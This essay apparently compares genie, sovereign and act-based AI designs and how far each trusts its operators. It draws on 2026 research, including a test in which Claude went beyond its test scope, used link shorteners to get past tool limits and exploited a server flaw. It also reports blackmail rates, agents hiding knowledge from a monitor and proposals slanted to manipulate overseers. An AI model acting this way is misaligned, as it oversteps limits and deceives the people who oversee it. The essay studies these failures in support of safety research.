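The last row of the table supports Christiano. In the advice examples, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it with them. The training still carried over to situations where the AI itself had tools and a motive to misbehave, and it used about a twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of explained examples. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, the rate of misbehavior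 rose from 1 percent to 19 percent. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about that statement and stories about admirable AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent.

The models learned mostly from written examples and documents, so these methods aren't approval training in Christiano's sense. But the results bear on his broader claim that systems can learn restraint without anyone writing a formula for it. They suggest that systems can learn it if the training conveys the reasons and not just the right answers. They also suggest that the obvious first attempt may fail while appearing to work.

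Work from later in 2026 offers mixed evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training methods against ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't optimized for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Christiano had argued for leaving learnable problems to people with better tools, and the tools now do some of the research themselves. But all ten failures already had public tests, so nobody had to rely on a judge who might be fooled.

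Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside neural networks, gives a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Christiano had hoped that a judge could stay ahead of a clever producer by examining how it reached its answer, but a language model's written reasoning, which is the easiest thing to examine, is becoming less complete. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to read the network's internal activity directly.

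Even good behavior across many situations wouldn't reassure everyone. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher evhub considered most current language models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. Yudkowsky's position in 2016 was similar in form.

### Do today's agents stay within their tasks?

Yudkowsky's pink-cars example was about the word "just". Companies now use agents to do jobs with real tools, which gives some idea of how well a system trained partly on approval interprets that word.

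In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it had real internet access. It ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

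Retrieving one piece of data is a good example of a task in Yudkowsky's sense, but the model evidently didn't treat the edge of the simulation as a limit on its methods. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published after this and similar incidents, names motivated reasoning and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" as two alignment problems behind them.

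Milder cases may be more typical of ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool. In other cases, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. The company found minimal real-world impact. Still, Yudkowsky's genie would have asked its user at these points, and an act-based agent would have predicted that the user would object, since few people who set a limit want the machine to find a way past it.

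These incidents don't test either design, because nobody built the agents to either specification. Today's developers combine several kinds of training instead. OpenAI rates its models' answers on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and on whether users like them. Kutasov and colleagues describe training Claude on a mixture of documents, model answers and a wide range of reinforcement learning environments.

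Some of those signals are a form of approval, and others reward the result. An agent rewarded for finishing a hard job can learn that getting around an obstacle brings the reward, even if it has also learned that people generally dislike this. Nobody has shown that this happened in the incidents of 2026, but the ordinary agents in MONA's loan experiment had the same combination of approval and reward for results. A monitor rated the summary, the right decision earned a reward, and the agents learned to do well on both by hiding what they knew.

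## How much does each design trust its operators?

Even if an agent stayed within its tasks and never looked for a way around a limit, its operators could still cause a disaster. They might want something terrible, they might pursue a decent goal with bad judgment, or a machine might talk them into a mistake. Both the genie and the act-based agent carry these risks. A sovereign, by contrast, takes no orders once it is running.

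### Temptation

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Moral hazards in AGI development*, used the term *moral hazard* for cases in which the people directing a powerful AI give in to the temptation to use it in ways that everyone else would regard as bad. His example was declaring themselves God-Emperors. (Economists use the term differently, for people who take more risks because somebody else bears the cost.)

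A genie's users are tempted to use it selfishly for as long as they have it. According to Yudkowsky's Arbital page on genies, a sovereign's programmers and users are tempted mainly during development, when they may not yet have any special power over other people. After that, nobody can give the sovereign a selfish order, whereas a genie's operators can give one at any time, and each finished task may leave them more powerful. Someone who joined the project to cure diseases may have different goals once it has made her the most powerful person in the country.

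The sovereign's programmers have to resist temptation for only a few years, but their failure would be harder to undo. If one of them secretly programs it to pursue his own wishes, it will keep doing so even after everyone has found out.

Yudkowsky saw the ongoing temptation a genie poses to its programmers as a reason to want a sovereign eventually, though he thought a sovereign's safety problems were far too difficult for it to be the first AGI. He advised anyone who recommends overseeing the programmers in the meantime to think hard about moral hazard in the overseers. Unless both groups have to agree on a task before the genie carries it out, oversight may just move the temptation to people who are even less trustworthy.

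Suppose each group has a 10 percent chance of giving in, independently of the other. The chance of abuse is then 19 percent (1 − 0.9²) if either group can command the genie alone, but 1 percent (0.1²) if both must agree. Groups that work together may well give in together, so the true benefit is probably smaller. Yudkowsky also insisted that each veto work in practice. A programmers' veto offers little protection if the overseers could rebuild the technology in a month so that it responded only to them.

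Christiano's agents need well-meaning users too, and his argument that most wrong predictions would be harmless assumed that people behave responsibly. An agent that accurately predicts a tyrant's wishes will serve him, and will help him acquire resources if he wants them. In Christiano's picture, people and their AI systems grow more capable together, so the temptation to abuse power might be less concentrated than in a project preparing a pivotal act. But this is an inference from his picture, and it fails if one group's agents are far ahead of everyone else's.

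### Users who can keep up

A genie's operators have to choose tasks whose results will be good in the long run, because the genie doesn't consider that question. In the comments on Arbital, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI isn't supposed to forecast a million years ahead and that this part "is up to the humans". If you order a brain-scanning device from a genie and its safeguards work, it builds the device safely, but it doesn't consider whether fifty sped-up researchers should have a 190-year head start on everyone else. Christiano added that the operators would be working with other genies when they made such choices. He called this a key fact and didn't think it should be controversial.

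An act-based agent makes more of the choices itself, but it can't be more far-sighted than its user. In the Arbital article that introduced these agents, Christiano called this their common fundamental drawback, and also in some sense the reason they are robust. The agent doesn't take an action if people can't understand how it helps them achieve their goals, so users need to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems.

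Christiano recognized that this sounds demanding, but gave three reasons why it might be realistic. Users can use all the technology they have, including other act-based agents. They can also take much longer over a decision than the AI does, so they only need to come close to matching its ability. He thought it would be fine if a person needed a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI makes in a few seconds. Finally, users can delegate the job to people they trust, such as engineers at Google, as they already do.

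Allowing the person three days to evaluate a five-second decision is generous, but an AI that makes a decision every five seconds will make about 50,000 more in that time, and it has to predict her verdict on nearly all of them. Extra time also makes up for slowness better than for lack of insight. A beginner who spends three days on a chess move will usually still play worse than a grandmaster.

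Delegating decisions to engineers helps a user who doesn't understand the technology, but her safety then depends on their wisdom and honesty. If a few engineers made these decisions for millions of people, they would face much the same temptation as a genie's operators.

Christiano expected people to keep up only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable, and he saw no strong case for planning much further ahead.

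A sovereign's users need no foresight, but its programmers have to specify something like coherent extrapolated volition correctly before they switch it on.

### Can people work out what they value?

Wei Dai thought that both sides were too optimistic about human judgement. In 2017, in a discussion with Christiano, Taylor and others, he asked how much outside support and correction people need before they can work out what they actually value. He coined the phrase "metaphilosophical paternalism" for this issue. To work out their values correctly, people would have to settle questions like which creatures are conscious and how to weigh the interests of people who don't exist yet.

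Dai thought that people's opinions tend to converge when they can check their ideas with experiments or proofs, and to diverge when they can't, as in politics and religion. He expected that it would probably take decades to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to build something like coherent extrapolated volition, even after somebody found a workable approach, and nobody had found one.

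Dai thought MIRI's researchers agreed that people need a lot of correction but didn't expect the difficulty of supplying it to stop them. In 2012, Christiano had imagined placing a person in a fairly benign simulated environment to think things through. Dai complained that by 2017 Christiano's plan instead left people in a hostile world, where they had to deal with messages from superintelligent AIs under time pressure, and some of those messages might be designed to mislead them.

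This criticism is weaker against a genie than against a sovereign. Another participant reminded Dai that Yudkowsky now preferred to build a genie first. Dai replied that if the plan was to gain enough time to work on human values at leisure, he might disagree with MIRI much less than he had thought. But the genie only gives people time to look for the correction they need, and they may lose interest in looking once they have the genie.

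To make the disagreement with Christiano more concrete, Taylor imagined an AI that puts a group of people in a secure box with food and housing, acquires as much power as it can while keeping the box intact, and asks them after 100 years what to do next. She acknowledged that the proposal was unsatisfying in some ways, for example because only the people in the box survive.

Christiano thought the people in the box wouldn't have to be especially wise. One person thinking for a day would do fine, he wrote, and ten people thinking for ten days would do better. They only had to be "good enough to make any progress at all" towards becoming smarter while keeping their values. They could leave the harder questions until later, and the AI wouldn't have to solve them either, but it would have to understand what it means to keep the people secure and give them control of its resources.

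Dai answered that progress on easy problems doesn't show that people will solve the hard ones. He added that the people would also have to leave enormous power unused until they knew how to use it safely, and asked what fraction of them would vote to go back into the box for another 100 years. Christiano thought many people would be happy to, as long as life inside kept improving. He pictured the box growing into something like a small city and then a small country.

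An act-based agent could offer something similar without a box. Christiano wanted it to follow its user's preferences about deliberation too, so if she would rather settle a question later, the agent tries to preserve that option. This helps a user who knows she is unsure, but it does little for one who is confident and wrong, because she sees no reason to wait.

Christiano also treated poor human deliberation as a separate problem from controlling AI. He called an AI *benign* if it isn't actively optimizing for something bad, and accepted that people with benign AI could still get into trouble through their own poor reasoning. He argued that the philosophical dangers Dai foresaw, even if real, would reduce the value of AI control research by at most about half.

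His calculation was explicitly crude. Let P₁ be the probability that people learn to coordinate well before they build AI that would be catastrophic without a solution to the control problem. Let P₂ be the probability that they do so before the next danger after that, which might be a philosophical mistake or a destructive technology. If there is no later danger, solving the control problem is worth 1 − P₁, the probability that people would otherwise have failed. If there is one, it is worth only P₂ − P₁. Christiano argued that

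$$P_2 - P_1 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - P_1)$$

If P₁ is 0.2, for example, P₂ has to be at least 0.6, so if people haven't learned to coordinate by the time they build such an AI, they must have at least an even chance of learning before the next danger. Dai said this seemed really high. The question was now about politics, and neither of them could settle it by thinking about the design of an agent.

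If people can't supply enough wisdom, their AI advisers may not be able to either. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, a later essay, argues that nobody has settled what values are, so anyone who reasons well about the subject should be confused or uncertain about it. The essay treats this as a reason for less hope that an AI can be both highly competent at philosophy and aligned with people. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discussed a related worry, that the wisdom of leading AI systems may lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

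### Persuading the person in charge

Kind and wise operators may still be open to manipulation. Yudkowsky (2016) argued in *User maximization* that designers who tell an AI to optimize something that includes an interaction with the user have told it to optimize the user.

His example is an AI that chooses a policy *p* to maximize the probability that it carries out its user's instructions. If the instructions can vary with the policy, it maximizes

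$$P\big(\text{it carries out } I(p) \mid p\big)$$

where I(p) stands for the instructions the user will give if the AI follows *p*. Suppose a genie has a 70 percent chance of painting every car on Earth and a 99 percent chance of painting every car in one city. If it has a 90 percent chance of talking its user into the smaller job, and otherwise attempts the larger one, its chance of success rises to

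$$0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.70 = 0.961$$

The designers can remove this incentive by writing the original order into the formula as a constant. The genie then gains nothing by getting an easier order. But the user may have a good reason to change her mind, and a genie still trying to fulfil her original order has a reason to ignore a new order or keep her from giving one. The designers want a genie that accepts new instructions without trying to influence them, and neither formula produces one.

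A behaviorist genie, which can't model minds in much detail, would avoid much of this problem. Arbital's page on it suggests that its makers might allow a better model of some of the programmers' intentions, as long as the AI couldn't use it to manipulate them. Such a model may not exist, since understanding what people mean takes much of the same knowledge as influencing them. The restriction would also be hard to monitor. If people had to approve every new subject before the AI could model it, and the AI proposed one every second, they could hardly keep up.

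An approval-directed agent can influence its overseer through the proposals it shows her. She can reject a bad proposal before the agent carries it out, but Christiano admitted on Arbital that merely viewing an optimized proposal might distort her judgement and corrupt the ratings.

Suppose an agent proposes draining a lake. The proposal might open with a frightening account of what will happen if nobody acts, compliment the overseer on her courage, and mention only in the last paragraph that the lake supplies drinking water. Every statement could be true, and the agent need not start out intending to deceive her. If proposals like this get slightly higher ratings, training will favor them, and the agent will learn what she wants from her distorted ratings. More time to think helps if she spends some of it away from the proposal, or with advisers who can show her how it is affecting her.

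An imitation learner has less reason to write such a proposal, since it tries to write what the user would have written. But Dai pointed out that other people's machines may still try to manipulate the user. Christiano replied that a window is benign but won't protect you from inputs that drive you crazy. He hoped that people with an AI that was both benign and powerful would be all right.

A finished sovereign has no operator to persuade, but its programmers can stop it while they are still building it. Yudkowsky observed that an AI that wants to improve itself also wants, by default, its programmers not to interfere.

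### Three operators and a dam

Three hypothetical operators each order an AI to open a dam's floodgates at noon, which would flood a crowded campsite downstream. The careless operator has forgotten about the campsite. The mistaken one has studied a map and wrongly concluded that the water won't reach the campsite. The malicious one wants to drown the campers.

Yudkowsky said that a genie should report the large effects it expects so that its user can check them, and Christiano said that an act-based agent follows its user's considered preferences. The outcomes in the table are inferences from those descriptions and assume that each AI works as intended and knows that the water will reach the campers.

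| Operator | Genie | Act-based agent | Sovereign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Reports the flood, and she cancels the order | Predicts that she would object, and keeps the gates shut | Keeps the gates shut |
| Mistaken | Reports the flood, but opens the gates if she still trusts her map | Keeps the gates shut if reflection would correct her, and otherwise opens them | Keeps the gates shut |
| Malicious | Reports the flood, and opens the gates when she confirms | Predicts that she would approve, and opens the gates | Keeps the gates shut |

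When the operator is mistaken, the act-based agent may do better than the genie, because it considers what she would think after several hours of thought rather than how she reacts to a warning at five to twelve. But the agent can also be wrong about the campsite. If the campers left yesterday and the dam is about to burst, an agent that overrules her for her own good causes the disaster. She would probably want the agent to tell her what it knows and ask her what to do, so a good act-based agent would behave much like the genie here.

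The malicious operator defeats both designs, with one possible exception. Yudkowsky also wanted a genie not to harm bystanders, and it would refuse the order if its makers made that a rule no user could waive. Otherwise, protection depends on the choice of operators. Under Yudkowsky's arrangement, a second group would have to agree to open the gates. Christiano had suggested that a democracy could act as the overseer. One person's wish to drown the campers would then have little influence.

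The sovereign looks best in the table only on the assumption that it works. If it has the wrong idea of what people value, it may open the gates by itself, and even a good operator can't order it to stop.

### Rules that outrank the operator

AI companies now publish rules that limit what people can order their models to do. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's own rules override instructions from developers who build products with its models, and developers' instructions generally override users'. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution lists a few things Claude should never do, whoever asks, including helping a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Claude is also meant to refuse to help with illegitimate grabs for power in general, even if Anthropic asks.

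A model that followed such rules would refuse to open the floodgates for the malicious operator if it recognized what she was doing. In this one respect, it would be more like a sovereign than a genie, because she couldn't overrule it.

These rules restrain a company's customers more than the company itself, because its staff could train a model without them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group might use AI to seize power. In the past, anyone who tried this needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that did the same work would remove that obstacle. The report's main concerns are AI systems loyal to a single leader, loyalties that insiders secretly train into widely used models, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

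Davidson and his co-authors recommended that developers prohibit their models from assisting coups, check them for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several parties. Sharing access serves much the same purpose as Yudkowsky's two groups. The report explains how such a coup could work but doesn't show that one is likely. Still, it describes the temptation facing a genie's operators in much more practical detail than Christiano or Yudkowsky did in 2016.

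Some people hope to remove the temptation. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, from an online forum, describes a hope that the first people with obedient AGI will use it to enforce a worldwide moratorium on further AGI development. They would then work out how to align an AI with human values and launch a sovereign before a sociopath could take control. Yudkowsky also wanted a genie first and a sovereign later. Until the sovereign was ready, though, a few people would control AI that they were preventing everyone else from building.

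## Which design did each side expect to fall behind rival AI?

Christiano didn't think a genie could keep up with unsafe AIs, and he wanted a safe AI that could. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could do one decisive job before its rivals arrived, which even a fairly slow genie might manage. But a project can stop everyone else from building AGI only if it is ahead of them, and it may lose that lead while making its own AI safe.

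### One order, 1,111 decisions

In the thread beneath Arbital's page on genies, Christiano worried that a genie needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision. People often can't make these decisions without AI help, and the AI systems that help them also need people to make decisions. Suppose a woman orders a genie to build a factory, and it asks her which country to build in. She consults other genies about wages, electricity and taxes. One of them asks how many years ahead it should look, and whoever answers may want advice too. Christiano expected the human effort to grow exponentially, rather than by some fixed factor such as 100.

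As an illustration, suppose each decision calls for 10 more, and this continues for three levels below the original order. People then have to make

$$1 + 10 + 100 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}111$$

decisions. At ten minutes each, that is about 185 hours of work, or more than four and a half working weeks. A fourth level would bring it to 46 weeks.

Now suppose the AI consults a person only 1 percent of the time and otherwise acts on a prediction of her answer, as Christiano's pseudo-genie does. There is a 1 percent chance that the original question reaches a person. If it does, she faces 10 further decisions, but each of those also has only a 1 percent chance of reaching anybody, so they add 0.1 human decisions on average. The expected total for one order is

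$$0.01 \times (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001) \approx 0.011$$

or about one human decision for every 90 orders. Extra levels hardly matter, because each adds only a tenth as much as the level above it. If people answered 20 percent of the questions instead, each level would add twice as much as the one above, and the exponential growth would return.

The figure of 0.011 depends on the generous assumption that one predicted answer replaces all the consultation a real person would have needed. The predictor must predict what she would say after taking advice from several other AI systems, which is harder than guessing her first reaction. If the machine still has to work through all 1,111 questions and refers 1 percent of them to people, those people make about 11 decisions per order. That is a hundredth of the genie's number, but it still grows about tenfold with every level.

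Christiano had already considered the cost of supervision in *human in the counterfactual loop*, where he noted that people's time is expensive and their answers are slow. If machines consulted people only rarely, one person could oversee a warehouse of thousands by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day, and similar machines could share what they learned from her answers. He accepted that a weak system might have to consult its overseer regularly, because it would have no other way to predict her answers well. His summary of a grant project, in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), says human control becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI improves.

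How much this hurts a genie depends on how many orders it has to carry out. Fifty people could share the 1,111 decisions and finish in under four hours each, if none had to wait for another. A project that needs only a few orders carried out could probably do this for each one, but a company that gives its AI thousands of orders a day couldn't.

### A genie that only has to win once

Yudkowsky's direct reply was that a genie needs no more computation than a friendly sovereign. That seems right, since only the sovereign also has to work out whether a job is a good idea in the long run. But it doesn't address how much of people's time a genie would take.

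The better answer comes from the idea of a pivotal act. Arbital's page compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome, a black ace is a disaster, and the dealing continues until an ace appears. Most new AI products are cards other than aces. Dealing 1 percent more slowly changes nothing important, but a card that raised the share of remaining aces that are red from 10 percent to 90 percent would be pivotal.

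Yudkowsky's genie is meant to produce a card like that, so it doesn't have to be better than its rivals at trading shares or writing software. With the brain-scanning device, a six-month lead would give the fifty sped-up researchers 5,000 years to work, instead of an "equal-speed arms race" with the rest of the world.

This also changes how powerful the AI should be. In *Minimality principle*, last edited in 2017, Yudkowsky argued that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan for preventing the AGIs that follow it from destroying the world six months later. He meant the plan that requires the least dangerous *thinking* from the AI, which may not be the plan that looks least risky to an engineer. For example, searching for strategies across every possible field is more dangerous than searching within one, so the AI should do it rarely and only with permission. An AI that had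 to match every rival could hardly limit its searches like this, since a rival that searched more widely would find better strategies.

The six-month lead is an assumption, however. A project has to build its genie, satisfy itself that the genie works, choose an act and complete it before somebody else finishes a more dangerous machine. If the act took ten orders like the one above, and one person had to make all the decisions, she would need about 46 weeks, nearly twice as long as the project has. More people would help only where the decisions didn't depend on one another. So human decisions can still make the genie too slow if the lead is short or the act is complicated.

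There also has to be a suitable act for a limited AI to perform. Arbital's page says that whether such an act exists is the central question about limited AI, and that the question isn't trivial because most interesting jobs require general intelligence. It is easy to build a system that is perfectly safe but can't change anything.

Christiano doubted that anyone would have such a comfortable lead. In an interview a few years later, he said it was conceivable that the first developers could take their time and still reshape the world, but he thought it much more likely that they would be working in a world already full of AI nearly as good as theirs. Their new system couldn't take over all the poorly protected computers on the internet, for instance, because much dumber AIs would already have done so. He also thought competitive pressure was, in some sense, the only reason there was a problem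 at all. If people could keep what they owned without competing, a cautious group could simply go slowly. (He quickly qualified this, saying that people would still want to get richer sooner, and that perhaps a third of the problem would remain.)

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggests that many acts by many people and institutions could together move humanity onto a safer path. This would take more coordination than a single project's act, but it might be more practical and require less extreme risk-taking. It would also make Christiano's concern more pressing, because safe AI would have to remain useful throughout the process.

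### A genie that can't think about people

The behaviorist genie, which can model minds only in a few approved ways, is the design that most clearly gives up ability for safety. According to Arbital, the restriction might reduce other dangers besides manipulation and mindcrime. The AI wouldn't try to predict a distant hostile superintelligence, so such a mind would have one less way to influence it. The AI would also find it harder to improve itself, because it would understand minds poorly, including its own.

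Arbital presents it as one of the few known restrictions that might make an AI easier to build safely while leaving it able to do something pivotal. But the page also calls the restriction very severe. It blocks several obvious ways of teaching the AI what people mean, even when they are only giving it a limited task. The AI's makers would still need to solve most of the genie's other problems, including corrigibility.

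The brain-scanning device shows the disadvantage of this design. The genie is supposed to build a machine that runs human brains accurately, but must do so without simulating a whole brain to test whether the machine works. This is one of the jobs the design is supposed to be good for. A genie under the same restriction would be much worse at ordinary work that involves guessing what a customer wants or how a competitor will respond.

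In his comment on the page, Christiano objected first to the loss of usefulness. He wrote that it would be "shocking" if people accepted such a massive loss for the sake of safety. He thought they would do so only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed, and only if a very well-coordinated group had taken over the world or the world itself had become very well coordinated.

He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine an AI that people could more or less control until it started thinking about them. He thought such a failure would be a "super scary bug", a sign of something deeply wrong that would cause trouble one way or another. If an AI would manipulate its programmers as soon as it understood them, keeping it ignorant of them wouldn't remove the underlying cause.

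Christiano's second objection seems strong against manipulation but weaker against mindcrime. An AI with perfectly good intentions might model somebody in such detail that the model is conscious, without realizing it. Keeping the AI from building such models would prevent that harm without hiding any bad motive. Christiano's first objection, the loss of usefulness, is mostly the argument about leads again, because Yudkowsky could answer that a project with a lead needs only one job done.

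### Would act-based agents fall behind too?

Wei Dai thought Christiano's design, the act-based agent, might fall behind rival AI. In a discussion with Christiano, he agreed that act-based agents need fewer confident answers to philosophical questions than other designs do. But he thought they would eventually have to compete with fully autonomous AIs for the resources of the universe, and he expected their dependence on people to be a serious weakness in at least one crucial area, perhaps speed, creativity, warfare, cooperation, self-improvement or space travel. The rivals might even start out as act-based agents whose owners had been careless with them. So Dai wasn't optimistic about the long run even if act-based agents turned out to be safe.

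Christiano replied that he didn't see why an approval-directed agent would be at a serious disadvantage compared with an agent trained to seek reward. Ideally, engineers would prepare all the training data in advance, so that the agent needed no human feedback while working. He wasn't sure this was possible, or that it was necessary if people could tolerate a very modest overhead for oversight, which he put at under 1 percent.

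That is a demanding target. If a judge uses 50 times as many resources on a decision as the agent does, it can check fewer than one decision in 5,000 if judging is to add less than 1 percent to the resources used. The effect of a 1 percent loss also depends on whether it applies to output or growth. A company that loses 1 percent of its output each year stays about 1 percent behind. If oversight slows the company's growth by 1 percent, it will have doubled in size only 99 times when a rival has doubled 100 times, and will be half as big. Dai had competition on that sort of scale in mind, though Christiano only wanted his agents to last until better thinking about AI replaced his own.

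Christiano conceded that an imitation learner would be at a disadvantage by default because it misses better actions that its user would never have thought of. He also acknowledged that approval-direction might be unsatisfying for safety reasons unrelated to philosophy. Imitation, the act-based design with the stronger safety argument, is therefore also the one more likely to fall behind. Making it competitive requires a way for people and AI helpers to produce better behavior for it to imitate.

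Christiano applied the same standard to conservative concepts, one of the genie's safeguards. Commenting on Yudkowsky's list of open problems, he wrote that an agent with such concepts would still be at a "significant disadvantage" to one without them. For example, an AI that makes only burritos very like the ones it has seen will lose customers to an AI that invents better ones. He admitted, though, that making imitation work would also take a lot of extra effort.

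Dai pressed the point again when they discussed a later version of Christiano's plan. He imagined that a trading partner proposes merging your AI with its own and sharing their resources, and claims that your bargaining power falls with every second you delay. Your AI can't find an obvious flaw in the proposal, but it isn't sure that you would consider the deal fair after careful thought, so it asks you. It also warns you not to read the arguments yourself, because a superintelligent AI wrote them and they might take over your mind. In this example, the human user slows the AI down and may also be the easiest part of the system to attack.

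Christiano answered that people could provide much of the philosophical guidance during training. If the AI learned good enough answers in advance, it wouldn't have to wait for its owner. If it couldn't learn them, he thought any other design would face much the same time pressure. He liked the example because he hadn't thought of bargaining as a competitive advantage before, but he still didn't expect the disadvantage to be large.

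Dai had another worry, which greater speed would not remove. Suppose an AI can defer to people, but doing so puts it at some disadvantage, and it gives its owner a persuasive argument for letting it pursue a fixed goal instead. If most owners accept, and those who refuse are left with the disadvantage, then most of the future goes to the unsafe design even though a safe one exists. Christiano's small overhead makes it easier for owners to refuse, but doesn't ensure that they will.

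### Any technique, or only the ones we understand?

These expectations about competition led to different research plans, which Jessica Taylor described in January 2017. She summarized Christiano's aim as finding ways to turn *any* AI capability into an equally powerful aligned one. Safety researchers were a small part of the field, so they were unlikely to invent a better kind of AI than everyone else and would have to adapt whatever techniques worked best.

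Suppose engineers made an unsafe AI competent using gradient descent, a method that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to improve its score. The score measures something close to competence. Christiano would look for a way to use gradient descent with a score that measured both competence and alignment, so that the safe system would be competent for the same reason as the unsafe one. If this couldn't work, he wanted to find out exactly why.

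Christiano believed that nearly every technical problem either can be solved or is impossible for a good reason. Taylor explained that this made his search for safe, competitive AI worthwhile even if it failed. Researchers would learn from a clear obstacle which part of the problem they had to make easier. The obstacle might also help persuade developers that they needed to coordinate, because no amount of cleverness would make safe AI competitive.

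The other plan, which Taylor called the "MIRI view", was to understand intelligence well enough to build it on known principles. She used the label for the views of Yudkowsky and two colleagues, since people at MIRI did not all agree. Her example was minimax, a rule for playing games in which you choose the move that leaves you best off if your opponent replies as well as possible. In principle, someone could have discovered it by paying close attention to how people plan. A programmer who uses minimax can explain why the machine made a particular move, because he can imagine making that move for the same reason. The three researchers wanted to be able to explain a much more intelligent machine in this way, and were suspicious of machines that nobody could explain.

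A genie could include parts that nobody fully understood, but only if its makers severely restricted what those parts could do. This restriction made it harder for MIRI to benefit when the rest of the field improved its neural networks, whereas Christiano saw such improvements as something to adapt.

Taylor found both sets of arguments at least somewhat compelling. She was still somewhat optimistic about Christiano's plan and pessimistic about the alternatives. She guessed that if the plan failed, it would be because finding one good AI system is far easier than converting every possible unsafe system into a safe one that can compete with it. So she thought some researchers should work on other approaches in parallel.

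Dai, responding to Taylor, said that Christiano was trying to match unaligned AI with the same mainstream techniques, while MIRI was trying to beat it, to stop unaligned AIs from rapidly improving themselves beyond anyone's control. Dai added that some people at MIRI, such as Nate Soares, might be aiming to beat unaligned AI because they were pessimistic about what would happen if safe AI only matched it, not because they expected that to be easy.

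Dai was more pessimistic than either side. He expected an aligned AI to be more complicated than an unaligned one, and so to take more work to design, maintain and protect. An AI built only to make paperclips can have a very simple goal, while a safe AI needs a human controller or some elaborate process for working out what people value, and an attacker can target either one. Its makers would also have to check that every new version was still aligned. Dai thought competitive aligned AI was almost certainly possible, so he didn't expect Christiano to find a neat proof that it wasn't. But he expected it to take longer to build, for many messy reasons.

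This seems the most serious objection to Christiano's plan, because research could keep making progress without ever finding either a solution or a clear obstacle. It is at least as serious for Yudkowsky's plan, because delay does more harm to a project that has to finish first than to one that only has to stay close to its rivals. In a reply to Dai, another participant said his own strategy was to build the minimum AI system that could stabilize the world situation, and so gain "a whole lot of time". That keeps the first system small, but a project still has to finish it before rivals finish theirs.

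### How often do people approve each step?

Coding agents give some idea of how long people are willing to approve an AI's actions one at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, originally asked permission before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls this default purposefully conservative and introduces a mode in which Claude makes those decisions for the user while safeguards check each action before it runs.

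Many users had already stopped approving steps individually. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on a study that Anthropic published in February 2026. More experienced users gave the agent more freedom. In August, Anthropic made automatic mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, though large businesses still had to choose it, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The classifier that checks the agent's actions adds only a little computation for each one, much as Christiano had hoped oversight would.

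The people who did approve each step weren't very good at it. In Anthropic's tests, they caught a disguised dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time, while the automatic mode caught 89 percent. In real use, serious unintended harm occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions in the automatic mode. Users may choose manual approval for riskier work, so the real-use comparison is weaker evidence than the tests.

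Christiano was right that constant approval would be impractical, and that a machine could sometimes do better than a person who has to answer immediately. But most of these decisions are much smaller than the ones he discussed with Yudkowsky. A programmer who lets Claude edit files without asking still decides what program to write, as a genie's user would. The classifier is meant to stop dangerous actions, which is easier than predicting what a particular user would want after several hours of thought.
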